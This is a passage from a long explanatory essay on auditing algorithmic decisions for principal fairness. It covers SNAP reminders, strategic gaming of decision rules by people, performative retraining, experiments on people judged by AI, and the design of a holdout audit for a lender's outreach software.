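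Zhou's main example is a pilot of text-message reminders in San Francisco for people on SNAP, the US food assistance programme. Recipients must complete an interview every year or lose their benefits. Zhou estimates that white and nonwhite recipients whom the rule would select gained about the same from attending the interview, but that the reminder did less to get nonwhite recipients to attend. Responsiveness to the reminder was also more closely correlated with benefit among white recipients (a rank correlation of 0.68, against 0.45 among nonwhite recipients), so the reminders were better at getting recipients with the most to gain to attend if those recipients were white.

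The evidence for this gap is fairly weak. Recipients opted in to the reminders, so the comparison relies on statistical adjustment. In a regression in the appendix that also allowed for differences by age, household size and other features, the reminder's effect on attendance did not differ detectably by race (coefficient 0.010, standard error 0.109).

Zhou also calculates how many nonwhite recipients the agency would have to remind to match the average gain among white recipients:

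| Share of white recipients reminded | Average gain | Share of nonwhite recipients for the same average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $39.37 | 29.2% |
| 25% | $21.97 | 50.2% |
| 50% | $12.22 | 71.7% |

Zhou interprets these figures as the extra outreach that nonwhite recipients would need. But the averages cover only the people reminded, and they fall as the agency reminds people with lower scores. If the average gain is still $12.22 when the agency reminds 71.7% of nonwhite recipients, it must be at least that high when the agency reminds 50% of them. On this measure, nonwhite recipients seem to gain at least as much as white recipients when the agency reminds the same share of each group, which appears to conflict with the paper's conclusion.

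The second case study concerns electronic monitoring of people awaiting trial in Cook County, Illinois. Monitoring is a burden, and a judge decides whether to impose it. A fixed table of risk scores produces the recommendation, so only the judges' decisions have overlap. Zhou can therefore estimate the effect of monitoring from those decisions and has to extrapolate only how judges would respond to a different table. Changing the table while recommending strict supervision for the same share of people (18%) reduced the worst-case gap in supervision between groups from 5.7 to 2.5 percentage points. Zhou calls this analysis exploratory and acknowledges that judges probably used information missing from the data. Allowing for a limited amount of such information gave a gap of 2.6 points.

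Zhou proposes that an agency audit its policy before choosing a remedy. The agency works out the most beneficial policy without any fairness constraint, then measures the gaps between groups in responsiveness and treatment effect separately. If a treatment works less well for one group, the treatment needs attention. If the group responds less to prompts, the agency can change the prompts, offer help with forms or make interviews easier to attend. A local SNAP office can do all of these, though it can't change the national eligibility rules. This approach seems sensible whether or not the SNAP estimates are right, because a constraint on who gets reminders wouldn't help someone who can't attend the interview.

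Zhou compares overall take-up between groups and deliberately doesn't estimate principal strata, which avoids the need to assume monotonicity. But equal take-up can hide unequal benefit. In the training example, 40 people in each group might take the course, but it might help all 40 in one group and none in the other. Principal fairness would detect this difference if taking the course were treated as the decision.

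### Feeds and assistants with many outputs

An email is either sent or not, but a video feed or a chatbot can produce a huge number of different outputs. A principal stratum is defined by what would happen to a person under each possible output. With K possible outputs and a yes-or-no outcome, there are 2^K strata, so ten outputs give 1,024. Imai and Jiang note that a decision on a continuous scale gives infinitely many strata.

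Successive decisions multiply the strata even faster. An assistant that makes three yes-or-no decisions in a row can follow eight sequences. Each sequence has its own potential outcome, so if the outcome is binary, there are 2^8, or 256, strata.

No realistic experiment can estimate so many. If a platform chose among ten outputs at random, it would learn ten outcome rates for each group, but it would need to determine the sizes of 1,024 strata. An auditor therefore has to simplify:

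| Simplification | Strata for ten outputs | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the outputs by strength and assume that a stronger one never causes the unwanted outcome | 11 | People whom a pushier message puts off; outputs with no natural ranking |
| Sort the outputs into two classes | 4 | Differences between outputs in the same class |
| Compare each output with a baseline | 4 in each of nine comparisons | How one person would respond to several outputs |
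| Use only the outcome under the baseline | 2 | Whom the system helps or harms |
| Treat the whole system as the decision, on or off | 4 | Which outputs are responsible |

The ranking comes from *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, which uses it for increasing amounts of bail. It also works for reminders that become more insistent, but not for the videos in a feed, which have no such order. Sorting outputs into classes is simple, but the effect of "showing a job advert" depends on which adverts the system showed. For a sequence of decisions, the auditor can study one step at a time and let the system make the later decisions as usual. This leaves four strata at each step, but the auditor can miss harm that two messages cause only in combination.

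One good reason to treat the whole system as the decision is that people's response to one recommendation depends on the rule that produces all of them, as McLaughlin and Spiess point out. A manager would take "hire" less seriously from software that recommends hiring everybody. One output can also change the outputs that follow. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that randomly chose users to see more videos of celebrities telling them to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. The likely explanation is that users enjoyed the celebrities and the recommender learned to show them more of the same, an effect that an auditor would miss by examining only the reminders.

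If a platform gives everyone the same assistant, the decision D equals 1 for everybody. The platform then satisfies principal fairness automatically, no matter how unequally people benefit. The auditor therefore has to compare the assistant's effects on each group.

### Experiments on recommenders and assistants

To measure take-up types by group, an experiment needs a randomly chosen set of people who receive no prompt, a record of what everyone did, and separate results for each protected group. Recent field experiments rarely have all three. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, for example, randomly assigned job seekers to lists from different algorithms, with no control group. It can therefore show which list people preferred, but not who would have acted without a list.

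In the most informative experiment, a random set of Kenyan entrepreneurs received a business assistant powered by GPT-4. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* found no detectable effect on average revenue and profit. But entrepreneurs who had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The difference came from which advice they chose to implement. The questions they asked and the advice they received did not seem to explain it, so an audit of the assistant's answers would probably have found nothing wrong.

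These groups differ in past performance rather than in a protected attribute. The result is still a reason to be cautious about assuming monotonicity, because an assistant that makes a group worse off on average must have harmed somebody in it. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer assistants give better advice, but their users still have to choose which advice to follow.

Platform experiments sometimes report results by sex and age, usually to find out who responds rather than who benefits. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (2026) tests for differences by age because younger consumers tend to be more exploratory. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (2026) tests a system that recommends comments using a language model's initial guesses about what people will click. When the guesses took account of gender, clicks rose mainly among males,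 and most among boys aged 17 or under (by 13.76%). Effects in different groups sometimes went in opposite directions, and the paper concludes that the system should learn separately for each group. Doing so may well increase clicks, but clicks don't show whether the comments benefited the teenagers who read them.

Some people never use an assistant. Poets&Quants (2026) describes a Harvard Business School synthesis covering about 319,000 people, in which 47.8% of men and 39.3% of women used generative AI. Access explains only part of the gap. eWeek's *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds* describes a survey that offered more than 17,000 Kenyan adults help with getting ChatGPT, and women were still 13.1% less likely than men to adopt it. An auditor who studied only the assistant's conversations would have no record of the women who turned it down.

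## When people respond to the rule itself

An email or an assistant affects only the people it reaches, but a decision rule can change people's behaviour before anyone decides about them, if they know the rule or think they do. Principal fairness doesn't account for this, because it treats Y(1) and Y(0) as fixed before the decision. Imai and Jiang mention extending the criterion to a dynamic system, but leave that to future work.

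One way to allow for such responses is to write the potential outcome as Y(d; rule), so that Y(0; rule) is what a person would do without the intervention if they lived under that rule. A person's stratum is then the pair Y(1; rule) and Y(0; rule). Changing the rule can therefore change a person's stratum, although a decision about that person can't.

Suppose an employment service announces a lottery for places on a training course, open to anyone who completes a free online computing module. Everyone completes the module. Most people just click through it, but some learn enough to find a job without the course. In Group A, 20 people do so, compared with only 4 in Group B, where people have less time to study.

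| | Each group, before the announcement | Group A, after | Group B, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would find work without the course | 30 | 50 | 34 |
| Would find work only with the course | 40 | 20 | 36 |
| Would stay unemployed either way | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Received a place | | 50 | 50 |
| Still unemployed after a year | | 40 | 48 |

The lottery gives a place to half of the people in every stratum of both groups, so it satisfies principal fairness. But the announcement helped five times as many people in Group A as in Group B. An auditor who sorts people after the announcement will count the 24 people it helped as people who never needed the course.

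### Changing the record or changing the behaviour

The people who clicked through the module changed their records without changing their chances of finding work. This is called *gaming*, the main subject of *strategic classification*, which studies decision rules that people try to satisfy by spending effort or money to alter their recorded features. Gaming changes the features X but leaves Y(d; rule) the same under every rule, so nobody changes stratum. The people who learned computing did change stratum, because they can now find work without the course.

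*Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (Bong, 2026) studies pure gaming. In its example, an agency offers a credit-building programme to applicants whose records suggest they would benefit. An applicant can improve their record by becoming an authorised user on someone else's credit card, which may do nothing for their finances. This is easy only for people who know someone willing to share an account.

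In Bong's model, a place on the programme is worth one unit to every applicant, and the cost of inflating a record rises with the square of the inflation. Each group therefore has a largest worthwhile inflation, ρ. If the agency announces a cutoff of k, it will in effect admit everyone whose real expected benefit is at least k − ρ. In Bong's example, ρ is 0.90 in one group (Group A) and 0.35 in another (Group B), which would mean that the same inflation costs Group B about 6.6 times as much.

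| Announced cutoff | Real benefit needed in Group A | Real benefit needed in Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 0.625 | −0.275 | 0.275 |
| 0.90 for Group A, 0.35 for Group B | 0 | 0 |

A common cutoff of 0.90 keeps out everyone whom the programme would be expected to harm, but it also turns away people in Group B whom it would help. A cutoff of 0.625 makes some of each error, admitting some people in Group A whom the programme would be expected to harm and still turning away some in Group B whom it would help. Only separate cutoffs avoid both errors, and the law may prohibit them. If inflating a score were equally hard for both groups, the agency could raise the cutoff for everyone by ρ.

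Principal fairness works fairly well in this case. People stay in the same strata, and if the groups are otherwise alike, an auditor will find that the agency admits fewer people from Group B within the same stratum. Gaming is a bigger problem for the estimates than for the criterion, because the same recorded features no longer describe the same kind of person.

*Learning to Personalize Treatments When Agents Are Strategic* (Munro, 2020) gives the example of a shop that wants to send coupons only to "reluctant buyers", who won't buy without one. The shop can see only whether a customer has left a product in the online basket, which at first only reluctant buyers do. Once the shop sends a coupon to everyone who does this, half of the "always buyers" copy them. The average gain from sending one of these customers a coupon falls from $3.75 to $0.83, although no customer's type has changed.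 Munro therefore defines a separate treatment effect for each rule.

This also undermines the method for designing a principally fair rule, because that method relies on past cases with the same features. In the shop's old data, nobody with a full basket was an always buyer, but under the new rule a third of people with full baskets are.

Munro found a similar shift among real people. Two waves of 316 online workers said whether they liked mathematics and then saw an optional algebra problem. The first wave earned nothing for solving it, and the second earned $1. The share who answered correctly rose from 29% to 48% among those who didn't like mathematics and from 56% to 71% among those who did, so a correct answer became a weaker sign of liking mathematics. The experiment measured only the answers, and Munro had to assume how much each kind of person would benefit from the treatment.

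Some randomness can reduce gaming. Munro's shop does best if it sends coupons to only 75% of the customers with full baskets, because fewer always buyers then bother to wait. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, recommend a random threshold for a different reason. With a fixed threshold, a person who can just reach it puts in effort almost equal to the value of being accepted, while a nearly identical person slightly further away makes no effort and is rejected. If the decision-maker draws the threshold from a wide enough range, effort and the chance of acceptance both change gradually from one person to the next. A random threshold may be hard to explain to a rejected applicant, though.

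Secrecy is another option. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines it for rules that include a fairness constraint, such as equal acceptance rates. If the decision-maker publishes the constraint, members of the advantaged group may exploit it until the gap between groups is wider than it would be without one. If the decision-maker hides it, fewer qualified people get through because they don't know what to aim for. Lv and colleagues suggest publishing a list of possible constraints and letting applicants work out from repeated decisions which one applies. This might suit an app that people use every week, but most people apply to university only once or twice, which is probably too few decisions to learn from.

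A more direct remedy is to ignore features that people can change without affecting the outcome, but the designer must first find out which features those are. Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, prove that when people differ in their ability to change such features, a rule that doesn't match the features' true effects can treat similar people very differently.

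### Penn and Patty's model

Penn and Patty model the other kind of response, in which people change what they do. For example, a tax office might use software to choose whom to audit. People decide whether to file honestly before the software evaluates their returns, and filing honestly costs each person a different amount, c. Avoiding an audit is worth r, which Penn and Patty call the *stakes*.

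Suppose the software clears 80% of honest filers and 20% of dishonest ones. An honest filer can expect 0.8r − c and a dishonest one 0.2r, so a person files honestly if

c ≤ r × (0.8 − 0.2)

The difference of 0.6 measures how well the software distinguishes honest filers from dishonest ones. If the difference were zero, nobody would give up anything to be honest.

Suppose the stakes are 1. In Group A, costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 60% of people file honestly. In Group B, costs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, perhaps because more people are self-employed and have to keep their own records. As a result, only 30% of people in Group B file honestly.

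| | Group A, stakes 1 | Group B, stakes 1 | Group B, stakes 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files honestly if the cost is at most | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Share who file honestly | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Honest filers cleared | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Dishonest filers cleared | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Cleared returns that are honest | 86% | 63% | 86% |

When the stakes are equal, the software has equal error rates for both groups but unequal predictive values, which is the usual conflict when base rates differ. Doubling the stakes for Group B raises its compliance to 60%, and the conflict disappears. But an audit now costs a person in Group B twice as much as a person in Group A, even if that person is honest and the software picked them by mistake.

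Principal fairness can't distinguish between these situations. Each person files before the software decides whom to audit, so under any given rule their return is the same whether or not they are audited. The preventable stratum is therefore empty, even though the threat of an audit is all that keeps 60% of Group A honest. Honest filers count as safe and dishonest filers as dangerous. The software audits 20% of safe people and 80% of dangerous people in both groups, so it satisfies principal fairness at every level of stakes in the table.

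Penn and Patty ask which of four criteria can hold at the same time. The first two are equal error rates and, for favourable decisions, equal predictive values. The third, *equal stakes*, requires a decision to have the same consequences in each group. The fourth, *aligned incentives*, requires that neither group comply less under the rule than it would without any incentive.

Their Theorem 1 proves that equal error rates, equal predictive values and aligned incentives can always hold together. The designer first adds enough randomness to the decisions to equalise the error rates, then adjusts each group's stakes until the same share of each group complies. Equal stakes can hold as well only if the groups' cost distributions cross at zero or above, meaning that at some non-negative cost, the same share of each group has costs at or below it. Penn and Patty give three examples with bell-shaped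 cost distributions, where a negative cost means that a person prefers to comply anyway:

| Average cost (standard deviation) | Comply with no incentive | What equalises compliance | Comply afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (1) and 1 (1) | 50% and 16% | No stakes for the first group, positive stakes for the second | 50% in both |
| 0 (2) and 1 (1) | 50% and 16% | The same positive stakes for both | 84% in both |
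| 0 (2) and −1 (1) | 50% and 84% | The same negative stakes for both | 16% in both |

All four criteria hold in the middle row. In the bottom row, equal stakes work only if the agency penalises compliance, which makes both groups behave worse than if it had done nothing.

In the tax example, unlike with these bell curves, high enough stakes would make everyone file honestly, because nobody's costs exceed 2. If the stakes were about 3.3 for everyone, everyone would file honestly and all four criteria would hold. The tax office would then be auditing a fifth of an honest population, at more than three times the original cost to each person it audits.

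Unequal stakes have precedents, and Penn and Patty point to means-tested benefits and fines that rise with income. Those depend on income, however, and a fine that depended on race would be much harder to defend. Making compliance easier would avoid the problem. Penn and Patty think this is usually harder than changing the stakes, but a tax office can at least send out returns with most of the boxes already filled in.

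The model also assumes that people choose their behaviour with the rule in mind. Penn and Patty say this fits tax compliance and benefit eligibility but not a medical diagnosis or a past criminal record, because incentives cannot change either of those.

### Experiments on being judged by AI

People may respond to the fact that an AI is judging them even if they know nothing else about the rule. In a study by Goergen and colleagues, 1,138 people rated their approach to tasks on two occasions at least four days apart. On the first occasion, the average on a seven-point analytical scale was 5.42 with no assessor, 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with an AI, so people adjusted their answers for both kinds of assessor, but more for the AI.

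The researchers imagined an employer who hires only people scoring above 6. By their calculation, 27% of participants would get the job with an AI assessor but not with a human one. Some of those people may have crossed the threshold only because their answers vary from week to week, and the hiring was hypothetical. The effect persisted in other studies, where participants had more to gain because their answers helped decide whether they could join a paid research pool.

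The adjustment depends on what people believe about AI. When participants first had to write down why an algorithm might also be able to judge emotion and intuition, they presented themselves as slightly *less* analytical than people facing a human assessor. Telling participants that a human would make the final decision reduced the adjustment but didn't remove it. In a sample representative of US adults, younger people adjusted more than older ones, so an employer using AI may get a less accurate picture of its younger applicants.

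Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, tested whether people also change the work itself. They paid 208 US online workers to write captions for 20 pictures and told each worker, at random, that either ChatGPT or a human would grade them. Each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its picture earned $1.

| | Human grader | ChatGPT as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 103 | 105 |
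| Average caption length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |

Workers with an AI grader wrote more in less time. They were also 9.7 percentage points more likely to use outside tools such as chatbots, as measured mainly by whether they pasted in text. Their captions were 12% to 21% of a standard deviation worse than other workers' captions of the same length, whether PhD students or an AI model marked them.

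The results for length and time follow directly from the random assignment. The quality result is less secure because the grader affected how much people wrote. Captions of 250 characters may come from unusually keen workers in the human-graded half and from ordinary workers in the other half. The same problem arises when comparing survivors in a drug trial if the drug affects who survives.

Both sets of experiments compared an AI with a human, rather than one rule with another, and neither tracked what happened to people after a decision. They are good evidence that an announcement can change what a system observes, but they don't show anyone moving between strata.

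### Decisions about other people

A person's stratum can also depend on what a system does to others. Suppose a town has ten vacancies for forklift drivers. If the employment service trains ten people, a job seeker will find work with the driving course but not without it. If it trains 100, the same person will probably stay unemployed either way. Statisticians call this *interference*.

Interference can also spread a rule's effects from one group to another. If the service trains mostly people from Group A and they fill the vacancies, some people in Group B who would have found work on their own no longer will. An auditor who sorts people after the programme has started would put them in the stratum of people who stay unemployed with or without training, and would find nothing wrong with how the service treated them.

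Principal strata can include other people's decisions, but the number of strata then grows rapidly with the number of people. *Sharp bounds for within-household encouragement designs with interference* (2025) sorts people by how they would respond to an offer made to them and to an offer made to someone else in their household. One type enrols only if both people receive an offer, and another benefits only if both take part. With two people there are four combinations of decisions and therefore 16 strata, instead of the usual four. With ten people there are 1,024 combinations and 2^1,024 strata.

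Writing the outcome as Y(d; rule) is a useful shortcut when only the total number of people treated matters, as in a job market, because the rule largely determines that number. It isn't enough for a couple, because each person's behaviour depends on which decision the other received.

### Retraining on people's responses

Developers usually retrain a system on recent data, which includes people's responses to the previous version. Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish two goals for retraining. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data that appear while it is in use would produce the same model again. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model, once in use, would make fewer errors on the data that then appear. If Risk(θ, θ′) is the average error of model θ on the data that appear under model θ′, a stable model minimises Risk(θ, θ_stable) and an optimal one minimises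 Risk(θ, θ).

Suppose a lender scores applicants, whose true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those at 0.50 or above would repay a loan and the rest would default. Applicants can add up to 0.20 to their scores by gaming. The lender starts with a cutoff of 0.50 and, after each round, moves to whichever cutoff would have made the fewest errors on the latest applications, in steps of 0.01. (Assume, generously, that it eventually learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.)

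In the first round, everyone with a true score between 0.30 and 0.50 inflates it to exactly 0.50, gets a loan and defaults. The lender raises the cutoff to 0.51, and applicants inflate their scores to 0.51. The cutoff rises to 0.60 and stops, because half of the people bunched at the cutoff would now repay. The model is stable, but a tenth of all applicants still get loans and default. A cutoff of 0.70 would be optimal, because everyone who would repay would reach it and no one else could.

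Now suppose half of the applicants belong to Group B and can't inflate their scores. By the time the lender has raised the cutoff to about 0.57, its records show that everyone scoring between 0.50 and 0.57 would repay. These are the Group B applicants it has been refusing. The lender lowers the cutoff back to 0.50, Group A's weaker applicants return, and the cycle begins again.

| | Cutoff at 0.50 | Cutoff at 0.57 |
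|---|---|---|
| Group A, would repay but refused | 0% | 0% |
| Group B, would repay but refused | 0% | 14% |
| Group A, would default but approved | 40% | 26% |
| Group B, would default but approved | 0% | 0% |

An audit's result depends on its timing. At 0.50 but not at 0.57, the lender gives equal treatment to people who would repay. It never gives equal treatment to people who would default.

Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, prove that this instability is general in the standard model of gaming, where the desirable stable points disappear if any share of people don't respond perfectly strategically. They regard this as a fault in the model, which assumes that people know the rule exactly and respond without error, and they propose one with noisier responses. Real lenders may therefore see milder swings. But stability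 would not make the lender fair, as Jin and colleagues' toy example showed.

Retraining can also undo real improvements. If the tax office's threat of audits makes nearly everyone honest, the latest data will contain few dishonest returns, and software retrained on them may recommend very few audits, which would make people less honest again.

Some people change their behaviour because a system will learn from it. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants who were told they were training an AI to play a bargaining game played more fairly. Lauren Treiman, the study's lead author, noted that other people might have different agendas.

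### Strata defined by two rules

A possible repair is to sort people by what they would do under both the old rule and the new one. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* already compares decisions made with and without a risk score, but it uses the same strata for both, which is reasonable only if arrestees don't respond to the score. If they do respond, a person's type could be

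S = (Y(1; old), Y(0; old), Y(1; new), Y(0; new))

The criterion would require that, among people of the same type, decisions under the new rule not depend on the protected attribute. No fairness paper appears to have proposed this, so it is an extension of principal fairness rather than an established criterion. Munro comes closest, by letting people's features and the effects of treatment depend on the rule, but aims for the best overall result. *Inference for Treatment Effects Conditional on Generalized Principal Strata using Instrumental Variables* (2024) offers suitable mathematics. It defines a person's type by how they would respond to an offer of treatment and how the treatment would affect them, and calls any set of these types a generalized principal stratum.

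Sorting people this way can reveal unfairness that doesn't show up in the ordinary strata. Suppose a lender announces that it will reward regular saving. In each of two groups, 30 people would have repaid a loan under the old rule, and another 20 become reliable because they start to save. The lender approves 40 of these 50 people in each group, so it appears to treat reliable borrowers in both groups equally. But it approves all 20 new savers in Group B and only 10 of the 20 in Group A, refusing the other 10 even though they also did what it asked.

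The extended criterion still doesn't detect the problem in the training lottery, which gives a place to half the people of every type. The auditor would need to separately compare how many people the new rule moved. Of those who needed the course under the old rule, the announcement moved 50% in Group A and 10% in Group B. The service made the same offer to everyone, so whether it is responsible for that difference is a moral question.

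Estimating the types would require an experiment that randomises the rule by office. People respond to the rule they expect to face, so randomising individual decisions under one rule can't show how people would behave under another. Munro makes the same point about ordinary A/B tests. The employment service would have to announce the new rule at randomly chosen offices, keep the old rule at the others and wait for job seekers to learn about it. The offices would need to be far enough apart that their job seekers don't compete for the same vacancies. The effective sample size would be closer to the number of offices than to the number of job seekers.

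Each office would also need a randomised holdout. Under monotonicity, this gives the mix of strata under each rule. But nobody lives under both rules, so connecting the two mixes requires a further assumption, such as that the new rule never makes anyone less employable. In the training example, that assumption would be enough to find the size of each type. The number who stay unemployed either way remains at 30, so the 20 extra people in Group A who can find work alone must all have come from those who needed the course. In most cases, several combinations would fit the data, and the service would still have to estimate how often it gave a place to people of each type.

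An agency that has changed its rule several times may have useful data. Harris and colleagues treat each rule as an experiment that changes applicants' features and affects their outcomes only through those features. In a simulation of university admissions, ordinary regression wrongly indicated that test scores affected college grades, and their method avoided the mistake. The method could help an auditor separate gaming from real change, though it wouldn't reveal anyone's stratum. It also fails if the university chose each rule to suit the applicants it expected.

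A holdout that people know about also weakens the incentive that the auditor wants to study. If the tax office made 10% of its audit decisions at random, the software's power to tell honest filers from dishonest ones would fall from 0.6 to 0.54. At stakes of 1, honest filing would fall from 60% to 54% in Group A and from 30% to 27% in Group B.

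## Auditing a deployed system step by step

Suppose a lender uses software to decide which borrowers to help after a first missed payment. An adviser phones each borrower the software picks and offers three months of reduced payments. An outside auditor wants to know whether the software treats two racial groups alike.

To keep the arithmetic familiar, let the two groups have the same make-up as Groups A and B in the example of identical records. A call takes the place of detention and default takes the place of crime, so a preventable borrower is one who defaults only without a call. The software picks 41% of each group. (Real default rates are usually much lower, which makes an audit harder.)

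### Naming the question in advance

The auditor starts by writing down the decision, the outcome, the time horizon and the protected attribute, and gives a copy to someone outside the lender. Without that record, the auditor could try several outcomes and report whichever looked best.

Here the decision D is whether the software picks a borrower for a call. Who accepts the offer of reduced payments would need a separate audit. The outcome Y is falling 90 days behind on payments within 12 months. Three months would be too short, because the reduced payments last that long and may only postpone some defaults.

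The protected attribute may cause the most trouble, since many lenders don't record race. The auditor can ask borrowers their race, though some won't answer, or guess it from names and addresses, which puts some people in the wrong group and can hide a gap between groups. The lender's lawyers have to agree to either method.

### Logging the software's picks

For each borrower, the lender's engineers need to save the inputs as they stood on the day of the decision, the software version, the probability of a pick and the pick itself. Many databases overwrite old values, so a borrower's income on file may be this year's rather than last year's. The engineers also need to record staff overrides separately, or the auditor will attribute staff decisions to the software. If another company supplies the software, that company must also give access, but it may claim that the inputs are a trade secret.

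The software should log its choice for each borrower before a lottery determines who enters the holdout. The auditor then knows what the software chose for each held-out borrower and how that borrower behaved without a call.

### Running the holdout

In the simplest design, a lottery assigns some borrowers in each group to receive no call, even if the software picked them for one. Senior management has to authorise this, because the lender loses money on every default that a call would have prevented. The auditor should run the lottery, so that nobody at the lender can quietly remove favoured customers from it.

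Advisers may phone held-out borrowers anyway. As in the drug trial, the auditor should still compare people by their lottery assignment and report the number of these calls. Some outcomes will also be missing, for instance when a borrower refinances elsewhere.

Under monotonicity, every held-out borrower who doesn't default is safe, so the auditor can calculate the share of them that the software had picked. That share is 20% in Group A and 33% in Group B in this example. For the preventable and dangerous strata, the auditor also needs m1, the default rate if everyone gets a call, which requires a second lottery that assigns calls to random borrowers. The auditor can then apply Imai and Jiang's formulas if the lender shares individual records or agrees to run the auditor's code.

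### How many borrowers it takes

The gap among safe borrowers is 13.3 percentage points. The reliability of a holdout in detecting this gap depends mostly on the error in m0, the default rate without calls. The formula also uses the share of borrowers who got no call and didn't default (40% in both groups), but this share comes from the lender's ordinary records, which may cover so many people that its error hardly matters.

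An error in m0 changes the estimated rate by 0.40/(1 − m0)² times as much, which is 1.6 times in Group A and 1.11 times in Group B. With 200 people per group assigned to no call, m0 has a standard error of about 3.5 points in each group. The standard error of the gap is then

√[(1.6 × 3.54)² + (1.11 × 3.46)²] ≈ 6.8 points

| Assigned to no call, per group | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors | Chance of detecting it | Extra defaults, both groups |
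|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.8 points | 1.9 | 50% | 40 |
| 400 | 4.8 points | 2.8 | 79% | 80 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 4.4 | 99% | 200 |

"Detecting" here means reaching statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The last column counts preventable borrowers whom the software picked but who lost their call, 15 in every 100 in Group A and 5 in every 100 in Group B.

The lottery can be limited to borrowers whom the software picked. Of 200 people assigned to no call, the software would have passed over 118 anyway, and the ordinary records already show how such people behave. With this limit, withholding about 30 calls in each group is enough to put the gap at two standard errors, and would cause about 15 extra defaults instead of 40.

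The preventable stratum is harder to estimate because its formula divides by m0 − m1, and both rates are estimated with error. The 25-point gap among preventable borrowers is nearly twice as wide as the gap among safe ones, but with 200 people per group in each lottery, it is only 1.6 standard errors. Raising that to two would take about 300 people per group.

At a lender with more ordinary customers, 6% might default without a call and 4% with one, so only 2% are preventable. If the software picks 50% of these preventable customers in one group and 25% in the other, as before, the auditor needs about 9,250 people per group in each lottery, or 37,000 in all, for that gap to equal two standard errors. Halving the preventable share while default rates stay about the same roughly quadruples the number required. Few lenders could run such a test, and splitting the groups further by sex or age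 would require even more people.

### Reporting with and without monotonicity

A call could cause a default. A borrower who would have caught up within weeks might accept the reduced payments, get used to them and fail to resume the full amount. The auditor should therefore report each rate twice. Ignoring sampling error, the example gives these shares of borrowers whom the software picked:

| Borrowers | Group A, monotonicity | Group A, no monotonicity | Group B, monotonicity | Group B, no monotonicity |
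|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 20% | 0–22% | 33% | 9–36% |
| Preventable | 50% | 44–63% | 25% | 21–58% |
| Dangerous | 80% | 60–100% | 80% | 0–100% |
| Would not default without a call | 20% | 20% | 33% | 33% |
| Would default without a call | 62% | 62% | 53% | 53% |

Without monotonicity, the two groups' ranges overlap in every stratum, so the data can't rule out equal treatment in any one of them. The bottom two rows stay the same because they depend only on Y(0). The lender could act on those rows, since they show that the software picks Group B less often among people who would default if left alone and more often among people who wouldn't.

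A lender that dislikes the result may try to suppress it or publish only the more favourable column. The audit contract should therefore guarantee the auditor's right to publish the whole table.

### Repeating the audit after retraining

If the lender retrains its software every three months, each version will be out of use long before its 12-month outcomes are known. The auditor can instead run each new version on the saved inputs of borrowers from an earlier holdout, whose behaviour without a call is already on record, and see which of them it would have picked. This requires the lender or its supplier to announce every retraining and let the auditor run the new version.

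The shortcut works only if new borrowers resemble the old ones and nobody has changed their behaviour in response to the rule, since that could change their strata. A small permanent holdout would show whether m0 was drifting. Frequent audits also produce false alarms. If there are no real gaps, eight independent tests at the 5% level still have a 34% chance of finding at least one.

### The ethics of a lottery

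At the Royal Statistical Society meeting on the Dane County trial, a discussant named King objected that the possible consequence, jail, was too serious for researchers to randomise. King also thought the trial was futile because it tested only one way of presenting the score, and raised doubts about ethics boards and consent.

Imai and colleagues answered that Harvard's ethics board had reviewed the trial thoroughly, and appealed to *equipoise*. This principle allows researchers to randomise an intervention when experts don't know whether it improves outcomes, because neither giving nor withholding it knowingly harms anyone. They also pointed out that cancer trials randomise drugs when the outcome is death. They had not asked arrestees for consent, partly because a first hearing lasts about three minutes and partly because the trial intervened on the judge, making the arrestee more like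 a bystander.

The comparison with cancer trials is a good answer to the claim that high stakes rule out randomising. The other replies are less useful to the lender. The Dane County trial randomised only advice, whereas a holdout overrides the decision itself and so directly affects a borrower who loses a call. Equipoise is also hard to reconcile with monotonicity, because an auditor who assumes that a call never causes a default can't also claim to be unsure whether withholding calls might reduce defaults.

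Scarcity is a better justification for the holdout. Suppose the lender can phone only 41% of borrowers. A holdout of 200 people per group frees 164 calls, which the lender could give to random borrowers whom the software had passed over. Withholding the calls causes 40 defaults, and reassigning them prevents about 42. The holdout therefore doesn't increase defaults overall, because the software here is no better than chance at finding borrowers whose defaults a call would prevent. With better software, the holdout would increase defaults. In either case, it harms some borrowers to the benefit of others.

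The lender can reduce the harm by randomising only among borrowers just above or below the software's cutoff. If the software ranks borrowers by how much a call should help them, swapping two people near the cutoff does little harm according to its estimates. But, as with any comparison at a cutoff, the result applies only to borrowers near it.

A compromise is to withhold 20% of calls to borrowers near the cutoff but only 2% of calls to those with the highest priority. This covers everyone the software picks. However, each high-priority borrower whose call is withheld represents 50 people in the analysis, while each one near the cutoff represents five, so a few unusual high-priority cases can change the result substantially. The lender could instead phone held-out borrowers after 60 days, if the auditor accepts an outcome measured by then.

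If Group B is much smaller, the lender must withhold calls from a larger share of it to get equally precise estimates for both groups. This would place more of the audit's burden on the people it is supposed to protect, so an ethics board should consult them before the audit begins.

### What the law requires in late 2026

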